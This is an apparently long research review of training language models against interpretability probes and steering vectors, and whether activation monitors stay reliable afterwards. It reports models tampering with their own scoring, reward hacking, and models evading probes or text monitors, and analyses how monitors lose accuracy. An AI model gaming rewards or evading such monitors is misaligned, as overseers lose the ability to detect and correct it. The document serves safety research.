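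Prasad and colleagues say that more optimisation could change the result, and Goodfire calls it "only a first data point". Its founders consider these techniques immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models at present, according to the host's introduction to their interview on The Cognitive Revolution. By July 2026 the company had nevertheless reproduced the method on a training platform it was offering in private beta.

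Accuracy is also a favourable case for training with a probe, because a model can easily find honest behaviour that earns the reward. It can state a fact it knows and retract a claim it doesn't know to be true. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* gives this as the likely reason for the result. The same review reports that in Taufeeque and colleagues' programming task, honest solutions became much more common when the reward included a larger probe penalty and when training kept the model's text closer to what the original model would write. When the penalty and this constraint were both strong enough, the models solved as many tasks as models with no incentive to cheat.

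A larger weight has the opposite effect in the toy model. The difference makes sense because the toy model's penalty leaves a hidden route that adds nothing to the loss. In the programming task, the term that keeps the model's text close to what it originally wrote penalizes unusual answers, and the model can solve the task honestly without incurring that penalty.

The review adds another positive result, from experiments by ariaw and colleagues on programming problems where models could tamper with their own scoring. A reward penalty based on a probe stopped the cheating in every run, although the probe was only about 80 per cent accurate. The penalty did better than a monitor that started from the true answers but that the experimenters had degraded to 90 per cent accuracy. A minority of runs also showed signs of monitor evasion, so stopping a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the monitor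 remains reliable.

### Byrnes's open loop

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* offers a general test for such methods. In it, Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that the straightforward approach to interpretability-in-the-loop training is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. He thinks the harm comes from a closed loop, in which the interpretability tool affects the reward and the reward reshapes the representations the tool reads.

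His counterexample is human compassion. People feel distress when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. On his account, the brain's reward system must therefore respond to particular activity inside a learned model of the world, much as a probe responds to activations. Yet people do not simply learn to stop believing that their friends are suffering.

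Byrnes explains this by separating beliefs from desires. In his simplified picture, beliefs are a learned model of the world, and desires are a function that scores how good a thought or plan is. Prediction errors update the beliefs, while rewards update the desires. He argues that a tool that reads the beliefs can therefore influence the reward without creating any gradient that makes the beliefs harder to read.

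The argument depends on how the tool's output is used, not on how good the tool is. In reply to a question, Byrnes says the tool could be a linear probe or a team of researchers who study the activations for a week and then score them from 0 to 10. If that score is used to update the activations they studied, training will put optimization pressure on even the researchers' verdict.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the belief system already contains two deceptive plans, one that gets detected and one that doesn't. Prediction error doesn't favour the undetected plan and wouldn't create it if it didn't exist. But if the system happens to carry out that plan, it gets a higher reward and will repeat the plan more often. A plan that only partly avoids detection can also earn slightly more, so learning gradually leads to one that avoids it fully. Byrnes still considers his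 setup much less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, because the reward cannot directly rewrite the system's beliefs.

Applied to the methods above, his test separates them quite well:

| Use of the probe | Activations it reads | Gradient through the probe | How the model can get a better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Those of the model in training | Yes | Any change in activations that lowers it |
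| Preference labels | Those of the original model | No | It can't, because the labels are fixed |
| Reward on the model in training | Those of the model in training | No | Different text, or drift in the activations |
| Reward on a frozen copy | Those of the original model | No | Different text |

When a probe's score is used as a penalty, training can directly change the activations the probe reads. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model instead, training can't change how that copy represents text, but it can still make text that scores well by chance more frequent, whether or not the text deserves the score. Byrnes's correction describes this problem. Goodfire's experiment used readability checks and a limit on how far the model could move to contain it.

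However, a language model has no separate stores for beliefs and desires, and reinforcement learning updates the weights behind both. The frozen copy protects the score during training, but the later monitor has to read the trained model, whose activations have changed. Byrnes's argument can't establish whether the monitor still works there. One reader suggested applying interpretability-based rewards only to the weights responsible for desires, but admitted that such weights may not exist. So far, the evidence comes from tests like the one where the detection probes went from 62 to 61 per cent.

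### Frozen and refitted probes

If activations drift during training, a developer may want to refit the probe periodically. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda worries more about this than about training against a frozen probe. When a frozen probe stops working, a developer can probably fit a new one after training, as Wehner and Fritz did with an AUC of 0.957 or more. If the probe is refit every 100 steps, training also acts against each new representation of the trait that a linear probe can find. The model may end up with representations that are hard to probe at all, which could also disable other interpretability tools.

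He concedes that refitting would probably make the training itself more effective. *BLOCK-EM* gives some support to this, since misalignment stayed lower when the penalty also covered the features that had replaced the original set.

A commenter objects that Nanda has not shown why refitting a probe is riskier than using one in the first place. Training against a probe can lead the model to give up the behaviour, to move the trait where a new probe can find it, or to move it where no probe of that type can. Nanda accepts the small risk of that last outcome at the start. The commenter argues that if the model then moves the trait to another linear direction, where a new linear probe can find it, it will probably do the same the next time, so the second round is about as risky as the first.

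Nanda replies that repeated refitting puts much more optimisation pressure on "the property of being probeable". The commenter's own assumption leads to a similar conclusion. If each round carries an independent 2 per cent risk of making the trait unreadable to linear probes, 20 rounds carry a risk of about 33 per cent. The risk stops accumulating only if the model gives up the behaviour. A long series of refits can therefore still be dangerous, even though no single refit is especially so.

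The commenter would go further and rebuild the probe at every training step, letting the gradient pass through its construction. Moving the trait to another linear direction would then no longer evade the probe, which could remove the incentive for such shifts. The commenter acknowledges that the model could still encode the trait in a form that no linear probe can read. Nobody in the discussion reports having tried this method.

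The one experimental result that bears on refitting comes from reinforcement learning. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained their probes periodically on the current model's activations, and that this made no substantial difference to how honest the models became. This casts some doubt on the expected benefit of refitting, at least when the probe is used as a reward. Nanda's fear is that new probes might stop working after many refits. It applies most strongly when the probe is used as a differentiated penalty, because each new probe then supplies a new gradient. A researcher could test this by training one model against a frozen probe and another against a regularly refitted one, matching them for behaviour, and comparing how well new probes of several types work on each model.

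## Whether the monitor still reads a steered model correctly

A monitor can stop working on a model trained with preventative steering, even though this training doesn't reward the model for fooling the monitor. The clearest sign is that Grant and colleagues found a low reading on the evil vector in their steered model.

### A reading below the original model's

The team ran four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without steering or an inoculation prompt and projected their layer 20 activations onto the evil vector. The original model averaged −22.9. The sign has no meaning because the next layer rescales the activations before using them, so only differences between models matter.

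| Model | Evil score | Projection, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned without protection | 91.7 | +5.7 |
| Inoculated with three prompts | 31.6 | +2.2 |
| Steered at strength 2 | 33.3 | −7.0 |

The evil vector roughly tracks behaviour in every row except the last, the steered model. The inoculated model has 34 per cent of the unprotected model's evil score and 39 per cent of its rise in projection. At that ratio of projection to evil score, the steered model's projection should be about 2 units above the original model's. It is 7 units below, and this 9-unit gap is larger than the distance between the original model and the fully evil one. A threshold one unit above the original's projection would flag the inoculated model and pass the steered one, although they behave about equally badly.

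Grant and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that steering made the model "intrinsically less disposed toward trait expression". That is true compared with the unprotected model but not with the original, since 30 per cent of the steered model's answers scored 50 or more for evil.

All four models processed the same evil conversations from the training set. The team averaged the projection over the tokens of each conversation and then over the conversations. The text contains the trait by construction, so the result bears on missed alarms. When the steered model processes an evil answer, its reading tends to be lower than the original model's, so a monitor that kept its old threshold would raise fewer alarms on such text. How many fewer depends on how widely the readings vary between conversations, which the published averages don't show.

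The measurement also leaves out benign text. If readings on benign answers fell by 7 too, the vector still separates evil from benign answers and only the threshold is wrong. Otherwise, the vector has lost some of its ability to tell them apart. The steered model didn't write the measured text either. Its own answers vary widely, scoring from 0 to 90 on one question that the team picked for its wide spread. A deployed monitor would have to identify individual bad answers, and an average over text the model didn't write doesn't test that.

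Two other measurements are more encouraging. The team followed the projection through training on 100 of the conversations. It went from −22.8 to −30.2 but varied by only 0.6 in the second half of the run, so the shift settles at a fixed size, and a developer could in principle measure it once and correct for it. In the experiments that steered with one trait's vector against another trait, lower projections went with lower trait scores, so the vector may still rank steered models correctly among themselves, even if it misplaces them relative to unsteered ones.

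### Before or after the steered layer

Training can compensate for an added vector by teaching the layers up to the steered one to subtract part of it in advance, or by teaching the later layers to respond to it less. No published measurement separates these two effects, so what follows is inference.

Let *a* be the reading before the vector is added, *s* the steering strength, and *k* how strongly the later layers turn the total into trait output:

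*y* = *k*(*a* + *s*)

The original model has *a* = 0 and *k* = 1. Suppose the output that best fits the training text is 0.75 and the developer steers at a strength of 2. Training can change the earlier layers to lower *a* to −1.25, or change the later layers to lower *k* to 0.375. Both changes give an output of 0.75 during training, so they have the same training loss.

A monitor can tell the two models apart even when their outputs match. Suppose the steering vector has been removed and a user's prompt adds 2 to the reading in either model. The model that subtracts brings this down to 0.75, and its output is also 0.75. The model that responds less has the same output, but its reading stays at 2. With a threshold of 1, the monitor passes the first model and flags the second. The second model's reading overstates the trait, because the same reading now corresponds to less of the trait in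 the output.

On this account, subtraction lowers the reading exactly as much as the output, so it seems harmless unless part of the trait reaches the output by a route the vector doesn't cover. An example is the model that gives in during arguments after its developer steered only against flattery. If that route adds 1 to the output, the model that subtracts has an output of 1.75 but still a reading of 0.75. In an unsteered model, the covered part of the trait would have raised the reading and set off the alarm for both parts.

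To test for subtraction, a researcher can run the same benign and trait-showing texts through the original model and the steered model, with the vector off, and compare the readings at each layer up to the steered one. If the steered model's readings are lower by the same amount on both kinds of text, that would mean the model subtracts a constant. If they drop more on the trait-showing text, that would mean the two kinds of text have moved closer together along the vector.

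To test for a weaker response, researchers could add the vector to both finished models at several strengths and compare how fast the trait increases. If *k* has dropped to 0.375, the steered model should respond a little over a third as strongly. Measuring the probability that each model gives to a fixed set of evil answers would be better than scoring what it writes. When Grant and colleagues added a pirate vector to an untrained Qwen3-4B at a strength of 3, the model scored only 0.1 out of 100 for pirate speech, so a test based on written answers would have found no response to compare. Yet training with that vector at the same strength cut the trait from 95.2 to 2.5.

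A third test feeds the original model's activations at the steered layer into the later layers of the steered model, much as *BLOCK-EM* did with its misaligned model. Any remaining difference from the original model's behaviour must come from the later layers. Real training probably changes both these layers and the earlier ones.

### A shifted reading and a lost direction

If a monitor's scores on trait-showing text fall, the amount of damage and how easily a developer can repair it depend on whether its scores on benign text shift too. Suppose the scores for each kind of text are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 for trait-showing text, a mean of 0 for benign text and a standard deviation of 1 for both. With an alarm threshold of 1, the monitor catches 84 per cent of trait-showing texts (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 16 per cent of benign ones. Its AUC is 0.92.

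The table shows how three kinds of change affect this monitor. The last column gives the false alarms that would result from moving the threshold to restore recall to 84 per cent.

| Change | Recall | False alarms | AUC | False alarms at 84% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 0.92 | 16% |
| All scores fall by 1.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 0.92 | 16% |
| Only trait scores fall by 1.5 | 31% | 16% | 0.64 | 69% |
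| Trait scores fall to the benign level | 16% | 16% | 0.50 | 84% |

After a uniform shift in its scores, the monitor misses more than two thirds of the texts that show the trait, though its AUC doesn't change. Moving the threshold from 1 to −0.5 restores the original detection and false-positive rates. The developer can find the new threshold from benign text alone, because the average benign score has dropped from 0 to −1.5 and the threshold has to drop by the same amount. That would help a lot with deception, where reliable examples are scarce.

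The drop in false alarms from 16 per cent to less than 1 is a warning sign, but a developer could easily mistake it for an improvement.

In the third row, recall is just as bad, but the scores on benign text haven't moved, so a developer who calibrates on benign text alone would leave the threshold where it is. Only labelled examples of the trait would reveal the problem, and moving the threshold would hardly help. In the last row, the direction is lost completely, and the monitor does no better than chance. If the trait has moved to another direction, where the two kinds of text are still 2 apart, a retrained probe gets back to 0.92.

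*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* measured a real case of the second row. The researchers removed refusals from a Llama 3 8B model, then trained it and a Mistral 7B model against a frozen harmfulness probe. The probe's average score fell for both harmful and benign answers until the harmful average dropped below the fixed threshold. The probe then stopped flagging harmful answers, although the models still gave them. This took at most five training steps on Llama. Fresh linear probes could still separate harmful from benign answers, with an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

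This is the uniform shift that Wehner and Fritz suspected in their own models. Both studies included a probe penalty in the loss, so neither shows that steering has the same effect. But a monitor on a real model can clearly fail this way.

Probes can also stop working without any steering. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 steps of continued training, and that realigning them restored their access to what the model stored. It concludes that monitoring a model during training requires an explicit procedure for recalibrating the probes. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes built on a base model often still worked on its instruction-tuned version. A test of steering therefore needs the same kind of control as a test of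 training against a probe.

A change in the best probe's direction doesn't prove that the old probe has failed either, because quite different directions can detect the same trait. The ten toxicity probes all did so with an average cosine similarity of 0.25. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* kept updating its linear probes during training, and they turned by up to about 90 degrees. Finding out whether an old probe still works after such a change requires testing it.

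That there are several such directions gives a developer some protection. If steering lowers all activations by *δ* along the trait vector, the score of a probe with weights *w* changes by

−*δ*(*w·v̂*)

where *v̂* is the trait vector scaled to length 1. Take a held-out probe that separates the two kinds of text as well as the monitor in the example, but whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the trait vector. The fall of 1.5 lowers its scores by only 0.375, so its recall drops to 73 per cent instead of 31.

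*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered best. The best steering directions lay closer to the difference between the two classes' average activations. So a developer who steers with a trait vector and monitors with a fitted probe is already using two directions. This protects against a shift along the trait vector, but it does not help if training also moves the trait out of the probe's direction.

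### When steering changes something else

A monitor's reading may also change because steering has changed a behaviour that nobody meant to change. In the three models that Tang and colleagues trained, steering changed refusals. The table shows their results for steering against hallucination, measured on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| Model | Harmful requests met, no steering | Harmful requests met, strength 3 | Hallucination, strength 3 |
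|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Compliance fell by between 39 and 85 points, and hallucination stayed at 70 per cent or above. On Llama, compliance reached its lowest point of 14.5 per cent at a strength of 2.25 and then rose. On a second test, XSTest, the smaller Qwen model still complied with roughly 25 to 30 per cent of unsafe prompts and the larger one with 37 to 43 per cent, at strengths where their HarmBench compliance was approaching zero.

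With steering against sycophancy, each model improved on one safety test and got worse on another. On Qwen2.5-7B, compliance with HarmBench requests fell from 20 to 14 per cent, while compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose slightly. On Qwen2.5-14B, the XSTest result got worse, HarmBench compliance was unchanged at 48 per cent, and a third test improved from 67 to 61 per cent.

The study did not measure activations, but its hallucination results suggest when a monitor would be most likely to clear a model wrongly. Steering pushes a model away from its hallucination vector, so the reading along that vector may well fall, as it did for evil. If it does, a monitor could pass a model that makes things up in most of its answers. Grant and colleagues also had a steered model that kept hallucinating, but they published the projection after training only for evil and sycophancy.

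The refusals also complicate comparisons between models. A harmfulness monitor should raise fewer alarms on a model that now refuses harmful requests, so the missing alarms should not count as failures. If the hallucination vector partly tracks refusal, its reading can also change because the model refuses more, even if it hallucinates just as often. Two well-matched models therefore need similar refusal rates on more than one test and the same training data, as well as the same hallucination score. Training data matters because, even without steering, Llama complied with 8 per cent of harmful requests after training on sycophantic answers and 61 per cent after training on hallucinated ones.

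### A trait that depends on the system prompt

Whether a reading is correct also depends on the system prompt, a short instruction that chat models usually receive before the conversation. Grant and colleagues used "You are an LLM chatbot." both in training and in their main tests. When they switched to Qwen's default system prompt for testing, most of the remaining evil disappeared. The steered model's score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, and the inoculated model's from 31.6 to 1.2.

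The unprotected model lost only 6.7 points, and a model steered with a random vector lost 5.3, so the default prompt doesn't by itself make an evil model behave well. Something about the two protective methods ties the remaining trait to the training context. Many backdoored models also behave well until a particular cue appears, though here nobody planted the cue.

A tester who used only the default prompt would conclude that steering had worked almost perfectly. Few alarms from the monitor would be correct in that test, because there was little of the trait to find, but they would not show how well the monitor works where the trait is still present. A tester could also mistakenly report obfuscation after checking the behaviour under the training prompt and the monitor under the default one. The evil answers and the low reading would come from different tests, in which the model behaved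 differently.

Context can also break a probe directly. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), probes trained on activations under one prompt scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on that prompt, where 1 is perfect, but between 0.16 and 0.73 under adapted prompts. Padding of the same length lowered scores by a similar amount, so the drop need not mean that the adaptation changed how the model processes the task. The paper concludes that a probe's failure to transfer does not by itself identify the cause.

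### The experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have tested monitors on steered models with the controls these problems require. Grant and colleagues steered models during training but used no benign text or probes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tests old and fresh probes on benign and harmful text, but steers models only after training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which uses trait vectors to audit open models, leaves to future research whether its readings survive fine-tuning.

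The experiment needs at least four kinds of fine-tuned model, all trained on the same trait-showing data:

- **Unsteered.** This model measures how far a monitor degrades through ordinary fine-tuning.
- **Steered with the trait vector.**
- **Steered with a random vector of the same length.** This one separates the effect of the trait vector from the effect of adding any vector at all.
- **Trained with a probe penalty.** Here the monitor is under direct pressure, so if the tests find no damage in this model, they are probably too weak to find it in the steered one.

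The models also have to show the trait to a similar degree. The random vector gave almost no protection, so a model trained with it is nearly three times as evil as the steered one. Stopping the unsteered and random-vector runs early would bring their scores down to 33, but would also give those models less time to drift. Training on milder data avoids that problem, but the models then learn from different text. The unsteered model that Grant and colleagues trained on milder data scored 34.3, almost the same as the steered model on the harsher data. It would be safest to make both comparisons, because if the steered model's monitor does worse in both, neither training time nor the choice of text is a likely explanation.

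The researcher then applies three monitors to each model: the original trait vector, a held-out probe and a retrained probe. The thresholds for the first two are set on the original model and not changed afterwards. The researcher should first run all three monitors on a fixed set of benign and trait-showing texts, which separates changes in the model from changes in what it writes. They should then run them on the model's own answers, since monitors process those in deployment.

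*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) shows one way to test a monitor in different contexts. It fitted probes for what a model believes and checked that they generalised to held-out datasets (AUC 0.947 on Qwen3-14B and 0.966 on Llama-3.3-70B). It then applied the same probes, without refitting them, to several fine-tuned models, using a plain prompt and three different system settings. A similar test of steered models needs to include the training prompt, because most of the remaining trait appears under that prompt.

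What counts is how the steered model differs from the unsteered one:

| Finding | Recall at the old threshold | AUC of the original monitor | AUC of the retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor intact | Same | Same | Same |
| Shifted reading | Lower | Same | Same |
| Lost direction | Lower | Lower | Same |
| Hidden from this type of probe | Lower | Lower | Lower |

If the random-vector model shows the same damage, the cause is adding a vector during training, whatever the vector represents. If the trait vector fails but the held-out probe still works, the damage is confined to the direction the developer steered with, and the developer can fix the problem by keeping a separate probe for monitoring.

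Five training runs of each of the four kinds, at about 15 minutes per run, would take around five hours on one GPU, though the probe penalty may add to that. At the steered model's rate, the standard 200 answers per model would include only about 60 evil ones, so a recall of 84 per cent would have a sampling error of nearly 5 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 31 per cent, but detecting a drop of 5 points would require about 1,400 answers from each model.

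Evil is the obvious trait to test first because the models and data already exist. Hallucination would be a more demanding test. Steering leaves most of the hallucination in place, so a working monitor should still raise many alarms, and anyone with a reliable source of facts can check whether they are correct.

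## Whether either use lowers the value of interpretability tools as monitors

Until someone runs such an experiment, a developer who has steered a model must decide how much to trust a clean reading, meaning one that raises no alarm. A monitor is valuable to the extent that a clean reading should lower the developer's belief that the model has the trait. A probe penalty can destroy most of that value. Steering adds no training pressure to destroy it, but a developer who uses the monitor to choose among steered models can still lose much of it.

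### What a clean reading is worth

Let *π* be the probability that the model has the trait before anyone checks. Let *m* be the share of models with the trait that the monitor passes, and *c* the share of models without the trait that it passes. Bayes' rule then gives

P(trait | clean reading) = *πm* / (*πm* + (1 − *π*)*c*)

Suppose the prior *π* is 20 per cent, and the monitor passes 10 per cent of bad models (*m*) and 95 per cent of good ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 have the trait and 20 of those pass. Of the 800 good models, 760 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 780, or 2.6 per cent, probability of having the trait. If training raises *m* to 70 per cent, 140 bad models pass and the probability rises to 140 in 900, or 15.6 per cent, which is not much below the prior. The share of alarms that are correct also drops, from 82 to 60 per cent.

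This calculation assumes that training leaves the number of bad models unchanged, but steering is meant to reduce it. The table compares four cases, in all of which the monitor passes 95 per cent of good models.

| 1,000 fine-tuned models | Have the trait | Have it and pass | *m* | Trait probability after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor not used in training | 200 | 20 | 10% | 2.6% |
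| Penalty hides the trait | 200 | 140 | 70% | 15.6% |
| Steering prevents the trait where the vector covers it | 50 | 20 | 40% | 2.2% |
| Same, but readings also fall | 50 | 35 | 70% | 3.7% |

In the third row, the 180 models that the monitor would have caught carry the trait along the vector, and the 20 that it would have missed carry it in other directions. Steering prevents the trait in 150 of the 180 and in none of the 20. The miss rate rises from 10% (20 of 200) to 40% (20 of 50), although no model has become harder to read, and a model with a clean reading is slightly less likely to have the trait than before. A researcher who reported only the miss rate would wrongly conclude that steering had damaged the monitor.

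The fourth row adds a drop in readings like the one Grant and colleagues measured for evil. With that drop, 35 bad models pass instead of 20, so the developer is somewhat worse off than without steering, even though steering prevented three quarters of the bad models. To compare methods, a developer needs the product *πm*, the share of all models that have the trait and still pass. If steering cuts the share of models with the trait to a quarter of what it was, *πm* grows only if the miss rate more than quadruples.

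No experiment has measured these quantities for steering, because measuring each one would require many models. Whether a model "has the trait" also depends partly on the developer's threshold. The steered model that scored 33.3 for evil is bad by most standards, but a model that scores 3 is harder to classify.

### What each use does to the miss rate

A probe penalty directly rewards clean readings, because any change that lowers the probe's score also lowers the loss. How far *m* rises depends on how easily the model can lower the score without changing its behaviour. In the toxicity experiment the probes lost little accuracy, but the harmfulness probe on Llama stopped flagging harmful answers within five steps. When *m* is that close to 100 per cent, a clean reading gives no information about the model.

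Preventative steering involves no such selection. A monitor's reading can still be too low for a steered model, as it was for the evil model, but training doesn't optimize for lower readings, and a developer can correct for a fixed shift.

Inoculation prompting uses no interpretability tools, so a monitor built from activations plays no part in training. The inoculated evil model's projection also stayed roughly in line with its behaviour. A developer can therefore use inoculation prompting and keep a trait vector purely for monitoring. But if the developer tries several prompts and keeps the one with the lowest projection, the vector is no longer used only for monitoring.

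### Selection through the developer's choices

A developer who steers has to choose a layer, a strength and a checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). If the developer makes these choices using the projection that will later serve as the monitor, they reintroduce selection for clean readings, through their own choices instead of the gradient.

This kind of selection is usually much milder. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example in which training ideas produce an aligned model only 10 per cent of the time, and a test correctly classifies 90 per cent of aligned models and 90 per cent of misaligned ones. If developers penalise the model during training for failing the test, and the test is easy to circumvent, a model that passes is probably still aligned only about 10 per cent of the time. If they instead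 run the test only after training, and discard any model that fails before trying another idea, a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. The 50 per cent figure follows from Bayes' rule, while the 10 per cent figure for models that pass after being penalised is a judgement about what gradient descent would produce.

A commenter on the post objects that it treats the ideas as independent, when most of them may work or hardly any. The objection applies somewhat to steering strengths, because every run uses the same data and the same vector. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the trait survives at every strength and an 80 per cent chance that it survives at none, and that the monitor still misses 10 per cent of bad models at random. A developer who tries ten strengths and keeps a model that passes will find one in 65 per cent of the cases where the trait survives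 (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and in practically all of the cases where it doesn't. The model they keep then has a 14 per cent chance of having the trait, almost as high as under the penalty, although no gradient has passed through the monitor.

Ten tries do less harm if the misses have a common cause. If the monitor misses the trait because the vector doesn't cover it, it will probably miss it at every strength, and *m* stays near 10 per cent. If the misses are random, the developer can undo the damage by keeping all ten readings, since nine alarms and one pass would be overwhelming evidence of the trait. The problem arises only when the developer ignores the alarms.

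Systematic errors can also mislead a developer who uses the projection to choose the steering strength. The unprotected evil model's projection was 5.7 above the original's, and steering at a strength of 2 lowered it to 7.0 below the original's. If the projection falls in proportion to the strength, it returns to the original's level at a strength of about 0.9. A developer who increased the strength until the reading looked normal would stop there, when the model's evil score was still above 60. Grant and colleagues avoided this where they could by choosing strengths based on the model's behaviour.

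A developer could also use the same vector to screen the training data, steer the model during training and audit the finished model. For example, a set of conversations might include 300 that contain flattery and another 100 that contain none but show the agent giving in to a customer who is wrong. Screening with a flattery vector might remove 270 of the first group and, by accident, 5 of the second. The share of sycophantic conversations without flattery would then rise from a quarter to 95 out of 125, or 76 per cent. Steering with the same vector does nothing about those 95, and the audit can't detect what they teach. Reusing the vector hasn't hidden anything, but a clean audit now mostly confirms that the vector worked for screening and steering.

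Some uses of a reading during training put very little pressure on the model to evade it. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes one for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in a task. Developers track an internal measure of reward hacking during reinforcement learning. When it rises, they stop the run, find and fix the tasks the model has learned to exploit, and resume from a checkpoint saved before the rise. The model might still learn a hack that the measure misses, but only by chance, since nothing in training rewards it for evading the measure.

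The effects of repeated cycles do accumulate, much as those of the ten strengths do. Each round removes the faults the measure can detect and leaves the others. Another commenter concludes that every such test is useful as a held-out test for only a limited time, and that developers should train against it once that usefulness has fallen to almost nothing.

### Interpretability as a held-out test

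In machine learning, a held-out test is material that developers keep out of training so that they can use it afterwards to check the model independently. Many AI safety researchers want to use interpretability the same way. They would leave a model's internals alone during training and look at them only in an audit, for example to check whether the model lies or schemes.

Critics objected to Goodfire's plans on these grounds soon after McGrath's essay appeared in February 2026. The essay proposes breaking the training signal into meaningful parts and choosing which ones to apply. One objection is that unless developers can correctly interpret every part, what they mean to keep out can enter through the parts they don't understand. BLOCK-EM gives this objection some support, because misalignment returned in the second epoch through features outside the penalised set.

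A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that internals deserve special protection because developers have nothing deeper to check. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought that led to it and the activations behind that chain of thought. But if the developer trains on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they can't tell whether the model has improved or its internals have become obfuscated. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* supports the first part of this argument, reporting that activation probes still detected reward hacking after models had learned to evade a text monitor used in training.

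The argument fits a probe penalty better than it fits steering. Steering changes the activations, but so does ordinary fine-tuning. The commenter wants to protect a detector whose output had no influence on the model. A monitor built from the steering vector is no longer fully held out, because the vector's direction influenced the model. A probe is still held out if the developer built it from other data and didn't consult it when choosing the settings.

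#### The burden of proof

The same commenter expects developers to assume that a method doesn't cause obfuscation unless somebody has already shown that it does, and to use it if it helps with capabilities or deployment. The commenter worries about this "inverted burden of proof" and cites the chain of thought as a precedent, saying that Anthropic originally optimised against it and that OpenAI had to write a paper to argue that this leads to obfuscation.

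Nanda replies that such demonstrations are easy to produce. Even if Goodfire never checked its own methods, somebody else could, and he would probably give the project to a junior researcher. But he thinks critics would have to show more than that obfuscation happens. They would also have to show that the method fails at its job, or that the tool it breaks was useful and important. That case was easier to make for chains of thought, because they are easy to read and clearly useful.

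Both have a point. A demonstration may be easy, but nobody has published the one needed for preventative steering, more than a year after Chen and co-workers introduced the method. A developer who wants to rely on a monitor is claiming that it works on that particular model, and should have to support the claim whether or not the model was steered, since probes can also fail after ordinary training.

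#### What there is to lose

Nanda takes the loss of a test set seriously but sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour and forbid training on internals. In his view, all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and how much damage each kind does is an empirical question. He also expects internals to help specify things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching.

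He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to be worth protecting. He doesn't know of any lie detector he trusts, and he describes the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany its models) as experimental and "non-load-bearing".

Under the formula, the effect of training depends heavily on how good the monitor was beforehand. With the earlier prior, if a poor monitor passes 60 per cent of bad models, a model that passes has a 13.6 per cent probability of being bad. If training raises that monitor's miss rate to 70 per cent, the probability rises by only 2 points. If training raises a good monitor's miss rate from 10 to 70 per cent, the probability rises by 13 points. So Nanda and his critics can agree about what training does to a monitor and still disagree about how much value the monitor loses, because they disagree about how good it was.

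The harm could grow as the tools improve. But training makes only the model being trained harder to read, and a developer who changes course can train the next model differently. A training process that depends on model internals for its results would be harder to reverse.

Nanda thinks frontier developers are unlikely to adopt such methods soon, because changing their highly optimised training systems would be a "massive pain". When a commenter asks why a probe's score couldn't count towards the reward, he concedes that this would be only fairly annoying. A commenter replies that the changes would take a few days at most. Adding a constant vector at one layer doesn't sound much harder, so engineering difficulty may not delay the adoption of steering for long either.

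### One set of tools for training, another for testing

Goodfire accepts that training with interpretability is in tension with testing with it. McGrath's possible solution is to use different techniques for each. This would fit how each is used, because a training tool has to run constantly with little compute, while an audit before deployment happens once and can be slow. He suggests training with sparse autoencoders and similar decompositions. For testing, he would reserve activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and agents that investigate a model at length.

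The benefit of a separate test tool depends on how well it still works after the model is trained against the other tool. Suppose each tool initially misses 10 per cent of bad models, and training raises the training tool's miss rate to 70 per cent. The developer can then rely on the test tool alone. If its miss rate is still 10 per cent, a model that passes has a 2.6 per cent chance of being bad, the same as before. If training has also raised the test tool's miss rate, to 40 per cent, that chance is 9.5 per cent.

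McGrath himself gives a reason to expect some spread. The most successful tools so far all make the same assumption about how models represent concepts, which he says limits how different they can be. If a model represents a trait in a way that violates the assumption, they may all miss it. He is more hopeful about activation oracles because they can express more complicated relationships. He also says all such solutions are hypothetical and need extensive testing before anyone uses them near a frontier training run.

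Nanda similarly argues for using a variety of tools. If linear probes fail, non-linear ones might still work, and if all probes fail, activation oracles might. But he says he doesn't know whether training against a probe damages these other tools. Researchers could test this by training a model against one of several detection methods and measuring how much worse the others become at detecting the behaviour where it remains. The toxicity study did a small version of this with held-out probes. Those probes kept working, but they were linear, like the probe in the loss, and the penalty was a weak test.

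With preventative steering, a developer can keep the training and monitoring tools separate with little extra effort, by steering with the trait vector and monitoring with a probe fitted on separate data. If the developer chooses the steering strength using a third measure, such as graded answers, that choice doesn't depend on the probe either. Separation doesn't help with parts of the trait that both the vector and the probe miss. A vector and a probe built from the same 1,000 conversations will tend to miss the same things, so the two sets of examples should come from different sources.

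### How much monitoring each method costs

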